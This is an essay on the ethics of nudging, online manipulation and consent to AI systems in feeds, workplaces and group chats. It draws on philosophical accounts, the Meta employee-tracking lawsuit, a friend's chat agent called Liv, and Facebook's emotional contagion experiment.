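The main reply to libertarian paternalism comes from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018). They distinguish freedom, in the narrow sense of which alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which is how far she controls her own evaluation and deliberation. If a government could get people to brush their teeth more often by flashing "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice, they think this might threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine knows why she is doing it,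 but the television viewers don't know why they are brushing more often.

Bovens (2008) argues in *The Ethics of Nudge* that the mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". For example, people buying a new car often add an expensive radio that they would never go back and buy the next day. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent, which suggests that they had been following a rule they don't endorse.

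Bovens also thinks a nudge has really changed what someone prefers only if the new preference fits the person's other preferences and survives without the nudge. Suppose Ruth feels warmer towards Mark after a month without seeing his rants, but the warmth vanishes the first time she sees one. By this test, the platform has prevented conflict without really changing how she feels about him.

Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people fully keep their agency, because nudges preserve freedom of choice and because everyone always chooses within some arrangement of options. This is a good argument when people can see that they have a choice, as with a friend suggestion, but users can't turn down a change to their feed that they don't know about.

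### Yeung's hypernudge

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, uses that term for a nudge that software personalises and continually updates from data. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit before the cake, by contrast, does it once, for everybody. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, though ignoring the hump means a jolt. The hump is the same for every vehicle, including an ambulance, while Google Maps, when a driver misses a turn, works out a new route from the driver's position and the traffic.

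Yeung describes three kinds of feedback in such a system. The software adjusts what a person sees in response to her behaviour and to trends across the population, and the designer receives data that it can store and use for other purposes.

The software might learn that Ruth ignores prompts in the morning but deletes replies when prompted after midnight, and that people like her calm down when they see family photographs. It could then prompt her only at night and show her pictures of Mark's children after every quarrel. Each nudge is mild, but together they would be difficult to detect because the software would try something else whenever she stopped responding.

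Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily strong. The re-ranking experiments described earlier had only small effects on how people felt about their political opponents, but they largely applied the same standards to everyone's feed. They didn't test software that learns what will soften a particular user, so we can't infer from them how well a hypernudge would work on Ruth. Yeung's point about scale is easier to accept, because a speed hump slows one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

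### Can Ruth notice it, understand it, resist it and undo it?

The three interventions on Ruth differ a good deal in how much control they leave her:

| | Notice it? | Understand its aim? | Resist it? | Undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prompt to reconsider** | Yes | Roughly, especially if it gives a reason | Yes, by pressing send | Mostly, since she can still post the reply later |
| **Friend suggestion** | Yes, but she can't see whom the platform left out | Often not | Yes, by ignoring it | Partly, since dropping a friend may cause offence |
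| **Silently re-ranked feed** | Rarely | No | Only if she suspects it | Partly, since she can find old posts but may be too late to answer them |

The change to the feed bypasses Ruth's judgement the most, mainly because she is unlikely to notice it. Even in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, where participants had installed an extension, most reported no noticeable impact. Someone who hasn't installed one has less reason to look for an impact.

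Some of the consequences are also hard to reverse. Suppose Mark loses his job and writes a furious post about his employer, which the platform demotes for its anger. Ruth doesn't see the post, so she doesn't respond, and Mark concludes that she doesn't care. Changing a setting the following week won't repair their relationship.

The friend suggestion shows Ruth a name but not why the platform chose it. The platform may be trying to bring the family together, or it may have found that people with more friends spend more time scrolling. Ruth can easily ignore the suggestion, but if she accepts it and then changes her mind, she has to unfriend someone who may notice and tell Mark.

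A prompt is much more open, but it may still not respect Ruth's judgement. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe messages that the ride-hailing company Uber showed drivers who were trying to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Drivers could see the message and dismiss it, but its arbitrary target exploited a well-known weakness, people's preoccupation with goals. A social network could try something similar with Ruth by asking, "Mark liked 14 of your posts this year. Still want to send this?"

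Hausman and Welch are more comfortable with cooling-off periods, which counteract flaws in people's decision-making without pushing them towards any particular option. A reconsideration prompt resembles a cooling-off period but does push people a little towards politeness, since platforms show it only for hostile replies. The push is weaker if the buttons for sending, editing and deleting the reply are equally easy to find.

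### What happened when platforms tried prompts

The best-known field evidence on these prompts comes from Twitter (now X) and is several years old. In 2021, the company announced that 34% of people who received a prompt had revised their reply or decided not to send it, and that after one prompt people wrote on average 11% fewer offensive replies. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), a randomised experiment on Twitter by Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico, found that users who received prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Part of the reduction came from tweets that people revised or deleted after a prompt. Prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and the tweets that had triggered prompts drew fewer offensive replies.

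The 6% is a better guide to the effect of prompts than the 34%, because people also edit and abandon replies when nobody prompts them. Nextdoor's figure for its Kindness Reminder has the same problem as the 34%. About two thirds of the people Twitter prompted sent their reply unchanged, so they evidently didn't find the prompt hard to resist.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the people who held back had changed their minds. Some probably realised they would regret their reply, while others may have worried that the platform would penalise them. Asking people a day later whether they were glad they hadn't sent the reply would help separate the two groups.

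Since then, platforms have gone beyond asking people to reconsider. Nextdoor offers a drafting assistant, and Roblox automatically rewrites messages. If prompts have less effect than a platform hoped, it will be tempted to replace them with changes that users can't dismiss, as they can a prompt.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Many people would call the re-ranking of Ruth's feed manipulative. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

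Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. They contrast it with persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's ability to decide, and coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. People who are persuaded or coerced usually know it is happening. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, they are tempting you, not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. Now suppose other friends know you worry about your weight and post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and decide not to drink, without knowing that your friends planned this. According to Susser and colleagues, these friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink.

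The second group of friends behaved much like a platform that secretly re-ranks feeds to improve people's relationships. If Susser and colleagues are right, the platform can't rebut the charge of manipulation by showing that Ruth and Mark now get on better, though it might still argue that the manipulation was justified.

Sunstein objects that it is too hard to say what makes an influence hidden. For example, must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to drive people from smoking to drinking, the influence would be hidden. By this standard, Ruth's feed can involve hidden influence even if she knows that software ranks it.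 She probably assumes that the software shows her what she is likely to click on, and doesn't know that it is managing her relationship with her brother.

Susser and colleagues also require that the influencer intends to hide the influence. Since it is often hard to prove that an influence affected someone's decision, they focus on *manipulative practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. They worry more about practices that target individuals and exploit their weaknesses, as a hypernudge can.

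In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk rejects the emphasis on secrecy. He thinks a manipulator is someone who aims to get a person to do something and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons for doing it. A mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed is manipulating him, because the chocolate doesn't show him why he should sleep. Klenk argues that some newsfeed algorithms are also manipulative, since an algorithm that maximises engagement will use whatever gets people to engage. He answers the objection that software has no intentions by arguing that it has aims or other states sufficiently like them.

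Suppose a platform tests 20 wordings of a reconsideration prompt and keeps the one that gets the most people to delete their replies. On Klenk's account, the platform is manipulating them, even if the winning wording includes a good reason. This seems to identify a real feature of the platform's conduct, because it would have used a misleading wording just as readily if that had worked better. But Klenk admits that his account is broad enough that putting a child to bed can involve manipulation, and he means it to be morally neutral. Calling a feed manipulative in his sense therefore doesn't establish whether anyone should object to it.

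### Graff's alternative

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, thinks manipulation is the wrong place to start. He describes a fictional user, Alice, who sees her friends' party photographs and grows dissatisfied with her own life. The platform then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Its algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing photographs like these. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it.

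It is hard to say who intended to manipulate her. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are too carefully controlled to reveal much. Every employee may be able to say truthfully that they didn't intend the result. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial. Pepp and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by asking whether an influence occurs partly because it tends to have a certain effect. Graff thinks this is an improvement, but that it is often impossible to explain why a deep-learning system produced a particular result.

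He proposes an *autonomy risk view* instead. On this view, influencing people online is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain. The wrong is a kind of negligence, like exposing people to asbestos. We can blame whoever exposed them without knowing which of them will get cancer or showing that anyone intended the harm.

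Graff identifies two conditions for autonomy. People must be able to act for good reasons, and their decisions must fit reasonably well with their commitments and plans. The second condition explains what could be wrong with a feed that makes Ruth happier. If she has decided to stay close to Mark despite his politics, hiding his posts works against that commitment. Sahebi and Formosa (2022) point out in *Social Media and its Negative Impacts on Autonomy* that social media can also impair the skills autonomy requires. People whose feeds hide infuriating posts get little practice in deciding when to answer them.

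Graff's criticism of the manipulation view applies better to feeds that maximise clicks than to wellbeing AI. When a platform demotes hostile posts to improve relationships, somebody has chosen that aim and a way of measuring it, so the intention to influence people should be easy to find, at least in internal documents. It may be harder to establish whether the platform meant to hide this influence from users, which matters if Susser and colleagues are right that manipulation is hidden on purpose.

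Where nobody intended the harm, Graff's view is more useful, but it needs evidence that the risk is real. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) similarly argues, against Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. Graff needs to show that people are generally less autonomous when algorithms curate what they see, though not that Alice in particular lost any autonomy. He leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

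### Is there a neutral feed?

Platforms can answer all these criticisms by pointing out that every feed has to be in some order. Sunstein and Thaler make this argument about a cafeteria whose customers tend to take more of whatever comes first. The director could arrange the food to make customers as well off as possible, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think the last option is harder than it sounds, because what people choose depends partly on the arrangement.

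The platform also can't avoid influencing what Ruth sees in her feed. If it shows the newest posts first, she will see more of whoever posts most often, and a random order could bury the news that her mother is ill. Critics therefore can't condemn the platform merely for having an influence. Hausman and Welch accept this much, since they hold that where nobody can avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible.

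But the defence doesn't show that all orders are equally good, since food could also be arranged to make people obese. Sunstein and Thaler use the argument to raise the question of which arrangement to choose, so a platform that uses it to avoid that question is misusing it. Hausman and Welch add that deliberately shaping someone's choice imposes one person's will on another, even if the choice would have been just as flawed otherwise. By contrast, if Ruth misses her brother Mark's posts because he wrote them while she was asleep, nobody decided that she should hear less from him.

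The defence also covers less than platforms might like. A feed must have an order, but a platform doesn't have to suggest friends or question people's replies. Nor does it have to learn when Ruth is lonely and arrange her feed accordingly. And while it is plausible that many diners have no settled preference between the first dish and the third, Ruth may know very well whether she wants to hear from Mark. The platform could ask her. (Tools that let people choose their own ranking come up in a later section.)

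Finally, platforms that have to rank posts can still tell users the aim of the ranking. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that healthier food is displayed more prominently to encourage customers to choose it. She thinks the sign might make the nudge less opaque and manipulative, but also less effective. Disclosure won't necessarily make re-ranking a feed less effective, since the re-ranking on X had an effect even though participants knew about the extension. Telling them exactly which posts had moved might have made more difference.

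A vague notice wouldn't be enough. Yeung compares two notices that Facebook might give its users if it wanted to influence an election. One says that the algorithm promotes Facebook's commercial success, and the other that it encourages users to favour the candidates Facebook favours. Only the second gives users a fair idea of what they might object to, though Yeung doubts that many would read it. Ruth's notice would be something like "We show you fewer of your brother's angry posts because we think it will help you get on." She might be grateful, or she might be furious and turn it off. Mark should get a notice too, because he is still writing to his sister and thinks she is reading.

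## Whose consent is needed, and can they refuse?

A notice would tell Ruth and Mark that software is managing what they see of each other, but it wouldn't let them refuse. Refusing is hardest at work, where the people asking for consent often also decide pay and promotions. Group conversations are also difficult, because one message can concern several people, some of whom would consent and some refuse.

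### An app that nobody has to use

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) asked people what they would need before they could meaningfully consent to a hypothetical app called Amellio. The app passively collects data from a worker's computer and a wearable sensor, then gives the worker insights into their own wellbeing. Its use is voluntary, though managers encourage it. This is a fairly mild case, because Ruth could refuse the app and keep her job, and it wouldn't message her about her jokes.

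The researchers recruited 15 people from 10 organisations in the US, the UK, Canada and India. They looked for managers, legal professionals and AI builders, as well as people used to negotiating from a weak position, such as union organisers. They held six focus groups, one of which had only one participant because of a late schedule change.

To give everyone the same definition of consent, they used a test from Planned Parenthood, a US organisation for sexual and reproductive health, which wrote it with sex in mind. Its initials spell FRIES. The last column applies it to Ruth:

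| Consent should be | Meaning | How Ruth's agreement to Amellio could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Freely given** | Nobody pressures or manipulates the person | Her manager brings the app up in her appraisal |
| **Reversible** | The person can withdraw at any time | She can delete the app, but the firm keeps her old data |
| **Informed** | The person understands what they are agreeing to | The consent screen doesn't explain how the app infers stress |
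| **Enthusiastic** | The person actually wants it | She agrees so that the reminders will stop |
| **Specific** | Agreeing to one thing isn't agreeing to another | She has to share her camera to get advice based on her calendar |

Participants disagreed about whether consent has to be enthusiastic. Some said that they often give a company their data without enthusiasm because they want the product, and they didn't see this as a failure of consent. They have a point, since few people are enthusiastic about workplace tools such as expenses systems. But enthusiasm matters more for an app that is supposed to make people feel better, because if most of the staff accept it reluctantly, they probably don't expect it to help them.

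### Four layers of obstacles

Chowdhary and colleagues sorted the obstacles that participants described into four layers. The deepest is the employer's power. The employer owns the computers, pays the wages and, in the US, often provides the health insurance, so workers have reason to worry about giving it health data. Participants also doubted that an employer would put wellbeing before profit. One participant once had to install software that reminded staff to rest their eyes, which also suited the employer, but he couldn't imagine the same employer telling a stressed worker to take time off.

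The next layer is the effect of that power on workers, who often don't know their rights and can't easily negotiate, hold the employer to account or say no. The researchers had suggested that a worker could raise concerns in a conversation with a manager and one of Amellio's developers. A participant with experience as a union organiser said this would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another participant, who is autistic, didn't want his manager to know, but his objections to the app were related to being autistic. An employer who asks workers to explain a refusal may therefore learn what they wanted to keep private.

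The third layer consists of risks from the technology itself. Enough harmless-looking data can support sensitive conclusions, which may be wrong, particularly about people whose habits differ from the average. One participant pointed out that a camera might also record colleagues, who hadn't agreed to anything.

The last layer is technical. Most software asks for consent only once, at the start. It also tends to make people choose between sharing all of the data and sharing none. Part of this is unavoidable, because an app can't tell Ruth how she slept without data about her sleep. An AI builder in the study also doubted that developers could cleanly remove one source of data from a system built on a neural network.

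Fixing one problem with consent leaves the others in place. Participants liked a redesigned consent screen that offered separate choices for each kind of data, but one still felt that her consent was assumed.

### What the participants wanted instead

Many of the remedies were meant to make it easier to refuse. Participants wanted employers to ask people to opt in, guarantee that nobody would suffer for declining, and give everyone time to think. One argued that managers shouldn't know who had signed up, because that knowledge can change what counts as normal in a team. Others wanted to negotiate as a group, or to talk to a mentor who doesn't supervise them.

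They also asked for evidence that the app works, a regular summary of who had received their data, deletion of that data when they leave the company, and an outside organisation to enforce all this. One wanted employees to be treated like shareholders, with some benefit in proportion to the data they share. Chowdhary and colleagues concluded that at work the FRIES test needs to put more weight on accountability and on giving people something in return.

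Some of the remedies conflict. If software asks for consent more often, people can change their minds, but they may also start clicking "agree" without reading, as one participant thought had happened with cookie banners. It is also hard for workers to keep their decision about signing up private while discussing it frankly with their manager. The simplest suggestion was to give each worker $500 for a gym membership or health technology of their own choice, and not ask what they did with it. That would work for Amellio, but not for software that intervenes in team chat disputes.

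Not everyone felt pressured. One software developer thought that singling out an individual would be coercive, but that offering the app to all employees at once would be fine. This seems right about the offer itself, but pressure may come later, for example if 19 people in a team of 20 have accepted and everyone can see who hasn't.

The participants were white or Asian and highly educated, had expertise in software, privacy or AI, and mostly worked in technology. They may worry about data more than most people, but they also tend to be better able to refuse than a cashier wearing a Burger King headset. They responded to a vague sketch of an imaginary product, so we can't infer from the study how many workers would refuse a real one. Microsoft, which sells Viva Insights, hosted the research, though the results don't seem like good publicity for such products.

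### Why European regulators doubt an employee's yes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Under its preamble, consent isn't free if a person can't refuse without detriment, and organisations shouldn't rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this to work in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It thinks employees are unlikely to feel able to refuse, so employers can't rely on their consent for most data processing at work.

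Pressure to agree raises the sign-up rate but makes it weaker evidence of what people want. Suppose that 60 of a firm's 100 employees are happy to have an agent in their chats and 40 object. If half of the objectors agree anyway because they fear the consequences of refusing, 80 people say yes, and 20 of them (25%) don't mean it. If nine in ten objectors give in, 96 people say yes, and 36 of them (37.5%) don't mean it.

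The board does allow exceptions. In one of its examples, a film crew will record in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there to consent to being filmed. Anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends, with no penalty. To give Ruth the same choice about an agent in a team chat, her employer would have to offer another channel where she could do the same work with the same colleagues. An employer can rarely do that, because those colleagues are in the channel with the agent.

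This rule limits what Ruth's employer can use as a justification for processing her data. If she has read the terms carefully and wants the agent, the rule doesn't stop her from using it, and her employer may still have another lawful basis for the processing, as a later section explains. This is a reply to the objection that the rule is paternalistic because it disregards what a competent adult has said.

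Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists criteria for valid consent to what software agents do, including criteria about power. The person consenting must be mentally fit, be paying attention, and have true and complete beliefs about the relevant facts. Nobody may coerce her, and the party asking may not mislead or subjugate her.

Singh also draws on the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between doing wrong and being to blame. Someone who harms another person without her real consent has wronged her, but may not be to blame if they believed she had agreed. An employer could be in this position if Ruth ticks the box cheerfully and hides her reluctance. The excuse is weaker for an employer who knows how hard it is for staff to refuse and never gave them a safe way to do so.

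### Meta's promise and the lawsuit

An employee who is happy to share data for one purpose may still worry that her employer will use it for another. Events at Meta in 2026 made this worry more concrete, although no court has found that the company did anything wrong.

In April, Meta began installing software on US employees' work computers that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and what is on the screen to train AI agents. When an employee asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on work laptops, according to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*. Meta said it would not use the data to assess performance, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). After weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the collection for 30 minutes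 and widened the exceptions, heise online reported in *After protests*.

Meta was also cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees it had chosen to lay off sued on July 13. All of them had taken protected leave, such as for illness or the birth of a child, and had asked for or received disability adjustments, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026).

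Plaintiffs suing Meta over layoffs allege that it used a "constellation" of AI-assisted systems to score, rank and select people. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the sources named in the complaint, including keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages, emails and "second brain" agents that Meta had trained on employees' communications and documents. The plaintiffs say the systems kept scoring people while they were on leave, so taking legally protected leave lowered their scores. It is unclear whether any of this data came from the tracking programme that Meta announced in April.

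Meta denies nearly all of it. One of its human resources directors declared to the court that business leaders chose whom to lay off, using criteria such as past performance ratings, location and specialised skills, and that AI made none of the decisions.

On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs temporarily. He found the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits". This standard is lower than showing they would probably win. He also thought arbitrators could later compensate the plaintiffs for most of the harm, including the loss of jobs and health insurance. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, because they might have to leave the country and that harm was probably irreparable, according to the order quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.

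The plaintiffs' prospects had worsened by the latest reported hearing, on August 24. In *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, Miller (2026) reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that they were likely to succeed. He said they probably wouldn't get a preliminary injunction, which would have preserved their jobs and benefits while the dispute continued. He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

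The case is relevant to consent whichever side is right. Orrick observed in July that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", and the same is true of almost any employee who wonders what happened to her data. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you…* (Reuters, 2026) adds that a majority of US workers have signed arbitration agreements. Arbitration is confidential, so a worker who uncovers evidence of misuse may not be able to share it with colleagues. Meta's agreements contain a narrow exception for asking a court to block an irreversible step, according to the version of the article carried by Euronext. The plaintiffs relied on this exception to get a public hearing at all.

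If Ruth's employer promises that a wellbeing agent's data will never reach the people who decide on layoffs, she has no easy way to check. Even an honest employer can't prove to her that it is keeping the promise. Regular outside audits would help both, provided the auditor reports to the staff as well as the employer.

Meta's tracking also affected people who had never been asked for consent. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the software takes periodic screenshots while US employees use hundreds of websites, including the workplace chat service Slack. If a colleague in London messages someone in California, a screenshot may capture her words even though her own laptop isn't tracked, and she has no way to pause the tracking.

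### A friend's agent in the group chat

Consent can also be a problem among friends, even though they don't have an employer's power over each other. Leonardo Borges, who works in software, built a personal AI agent called Liv on Anthropic's model Claude. He gave it an avatar, a phone number, a long-term memory and a sense of humour based on his own, then added it to nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with about 15 to 20 of his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes two months with Liv, based on chat records, Borges's notes and written answers from 12 group members.

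In a Portuguese-speaking group, a friend posted a photo of her baby. She was hurt when Liv didn't react, and asked it why. Borges and Gill think she expected of Liv what she would have expected of any friend. Nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in a memory store belonging to one member of the group, that the store could keep it from one conversation to the next, or that she had no way to inspect what was there.

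She had clearly accepted Liv's presence, and even wanted more of its attention, but that doesn't mean she had accepted what happened to the photo. Borges and Gill argue that consent to presence differs from consent to processing, and that existing ways of asking for consent treat them as one.

They trace the confusion to people's experience with private chatbots. When Ruth uses one alone, its memory is about her and serves her, and she can look at it. She may assume that an agent in a group works the same way, but Liv's memory could hold what everybody said, and only Borges controlled it.

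The two kinds of consent also differ when somebody changes their mind. If the group removes an agent, it leaves for everyone at once and everyone can see that it has gone, but the stored messages and any conclusions the agent drew from them may remain. Someone could reasonably let an agent join but refuse it other permissions. Whoever requests consent should therefore ask separately whether the agent may join, read messages that aren't addressed to it, remember them, and draw inferences about people. They should also say who can query the agent's memory.

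Borges introduced the agent, Liv, differently in different groups. In one, he asked each member individually. In another, one person reacted with "who da fuck is Liv?", which suggests that not everyone had been consulted. Friends had set up a third group specifically to try to break the agent.

Consent can also come too late. For the study, Borges exported chats from as far back as December 2025, although Liv became active only in February 2026. The researchers asked participants for permission to use the records. But any member of a WhatsApp group can export its history and give it to an agent, so people chatting today can't be sure that no AI will read what they write.

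Borges built the agent, was friends with the respondents and analysed the material alone. He and Gill call their study a preliminary evaluation, and we can't estimate from it how many people misunderstand what an agent does with their messages. But the baby photo shows that someone can welcome an agent warmly without knowing what she has shared with its owner.

### One refusal among five

Suppose Ruth and Tom are in a group chat with three friends, Bea, Joan and Samir. Bea wants to add an agent that will plan their evenings out and help smooth over quarrels. Everyone agrees except Samir, so Bea tells the agent to skip his messages.

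On Monday, Samir writes that he can't come to dinner on Thursday because he has a hospital scan. The agent skips this. Then the others respond:

- Tom uses the reply function, which copies Samir's message above his own.
- Joan writes, "Poor Samir, I hope the hospital is quick."
- Ruth writes, "Friday instead, then?"

Bea can fix the first problem by having the agent ignore quoted text. She could also filter out any message that names Samir, but the agent would then lose some of what Joan has agreed to share. Ruth's message doesn't mention Samir or the hospital, but it helps confirm that he isn't free on Thursday. The agent can reconstruct much of what Samir said, even though he has kept his words from it.

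Leaving Samir out when he declines to take part also makes the agent worse at its job. If he proposes karaoke and Tom answers "Absolutely not", the agent can't see Samir's message. It may see Tom's reply directly below a message from Ruth and conclude that he snapped at her. It could then offend them both by mediating a quarrel they never had. An agent that analyses ties would also have to ignore or guess at four of the group's ten pairs, because Samir belongs to them.

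One could reply that Samir is asking for too much. People often pass on each other's news. Joan wouldn't need his permission to tell her husband about the scan, so it isn't clear why she should need it to mention the scan in front of an agent.

Singh refers to Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on the context in which people share information and the norms of that context. Joan's husband will probably forget about the scan, and until he does, Samir can guess what he is likely to do with the news. The agent, however, may keep a searchable record under Bea's control and combine it with everything else it has on Samir. These differences justify giving Samir a veto over the agent storing his words or building up a picture of him, but not over his friends ever mentioning him.

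Singh gives the example of a photo of a user, Alice, with her friends. An agent that posts it on her behalf affects them too, so it should have their consent as well as hers. Consent is easier to arrange for a photo than for a chat, because the agent can ask before it posts a photo but has to read a chat message to work out whom it concerns.

The best compromise is probably for the agent to read and keep only messages addressed to it. Bea can then ask it to move the booking to Friday without revealing more than she would tell the restaurant. She would have to avoid requests such as "Summarise what we said this week", which would include Samir's messages. The friends would also lose the mediation, because an agent that reads only requests can't detect a quarrel.

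Alternatively, the other four could start a new chat with the agent and keep the old one for talking to Samir. But they would soon make their plans in the new chat, and he would hear about dinner last. He would be worse off for refusing, even though nobody meant to penalise him.

### When everyone has to agree

The obvious way to protect people like Samir is to require everybody's consent. Team Agent's developers did this by having all the members of a team sign an agreement before it joined. The difficulty is that unanimity becomes unlikely very quickly as a group grows. If each of *n* people agrees independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all agree is *p*ⁿ:

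| Chance that each person agrees | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

So a system that nine in ten people would accept has only a 12% chance of being accepted by everyone in a team of 20. In a channel of 1,500 people, like the one where Team Agent nudged two talkative users, the chance that everyone would agree is only 22% even if each person is 99.9% likely to.

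Consent also has to last. If all ten members of a team agree, and each has a 1% chance of changing their mind in any month, the chance that all ten still agree a year later is about 30%. New members make unanimity even less likely, because they also need a chance to refuse an agent that the team already has.

People don't decide independently. Members of a team tend to have similar views about technology, which makes unanimous agreement more likely than the table suggests. They also influence each other, sometimes through the kind of pressure that makes consent doubtful. In a team of 20 with a 90% acceptance rate, we would expect two people to object. If everyone can see that only those two are keeping the team from getting its new assistant, the two may well give in. The team would then agree unanimously, even though two members might feel that their colleagues forced the assistant on them.

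Requiring everyone's consent can also be unfair to those who want the system. If Joan is deaf and needs an AI tool to caption the team's meetings, a veto from her colleague Samir would shut her out of the conversation. Her interest in knowing what people are saying is stronger than his interest in not having his voice processed. It would be reasonable to allow the captions and delete them after each meeting. Samir would have a much better case for blocking a tool that scores how supportive he sounds.

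This suggests that a deployer should ask for less rather than press people harder. More people will accept an agent that answers when called than one that reads and remembers everything, so *p* rises. If the agent processes only the messages of those who opted in, fewer people need to agree, so *n* falls, though the leaks in Samir's chat would remain. Groups could also decide by majority, but then they need to settle what a majority may impose on the rest, which the next section discusses.

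### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Social networks have too many users for all of them to agree, so they rely on terms of service. The best-known dispute about whether accepting these amounts to consent followed an experiment on users' emotions, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and others saw fewer that contained negative words. Each time the feed loaded, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. The post still appeared on the friend's own page. In the control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

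People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations. Adam Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later described the effect as one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week. These changes in wording may not reflect a change in mood, since people could have been matching their friends' tone.

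Kramer and colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and that users gave informed consent by accepting the policy when they opened an account. Many users and researchers were outraged. Forbes reported that Facebook added "research" to the policy's list of uses only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Cornell University, where the other two researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

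The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed without knowing how this affected them. If a company may make such a change for all its users, it seems perverse to condemn it for testing the change on some of them first. Kramer said the reasons for the experiment included the common worry that friends' cheerful posts make people feel left out, and Facebook's concern that gloomy posts might put people off visiting the site.

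Meyer makes a good argument for running the experiment without consent, but it doesn't show that users had consented. By the FRIES test they hadn't, because hardly any of them could have known about the experiment and none could decline it separately from the rest of Facebook. The tiny effect is relevant to how much harm Facebook did, but not to whether users had agreed to an attempt to alter their mood.

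Political philosophers have had a similar argument about governments. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. As Singh explains, Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent an empty idea, since a government then rules those who consent and those who don't in the same way. Terms of service have the same defect, because everyone with an account counts as having agreed to the experiment, including people who would have refused if Facebook had asked.

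The participants' friends have received less attention. They wrote posts, perhaps including news of a bereavement or a new job, that the participants then didn't see. They were in the same position as the people whose posts Piccardi and colleagues demoted on X. Asking everyone who posted for permission would make such studies nearly impossible, because any feed contains posts by hundreds of people. Researchers can reduce the burden on them by changing feeds only briefly and leaving important personal news alone.

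### Do aggregation and notice make consent unnecessary?

Vendors have a simpler answer to these difficulties, which is to tell people what the software does and report only on groups. In *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Human Resources Director interviewed Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells staff-survey software. He distinguishes monitoring, which is often secret and leads to punishment, from "listening", which employers disclose and which yields only aggregate themes. His example is a company that tells staff at a quarterly webinar that it will analyse their questions in the chat to find out what matters to them.

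People at that webinar have little reason to object, because they know about the analysis before they type anything, they can stay silent, and the company is looking for topics rather than judging people. Granger also advises employers to earn trust by acting on survey results before they collect data passively.

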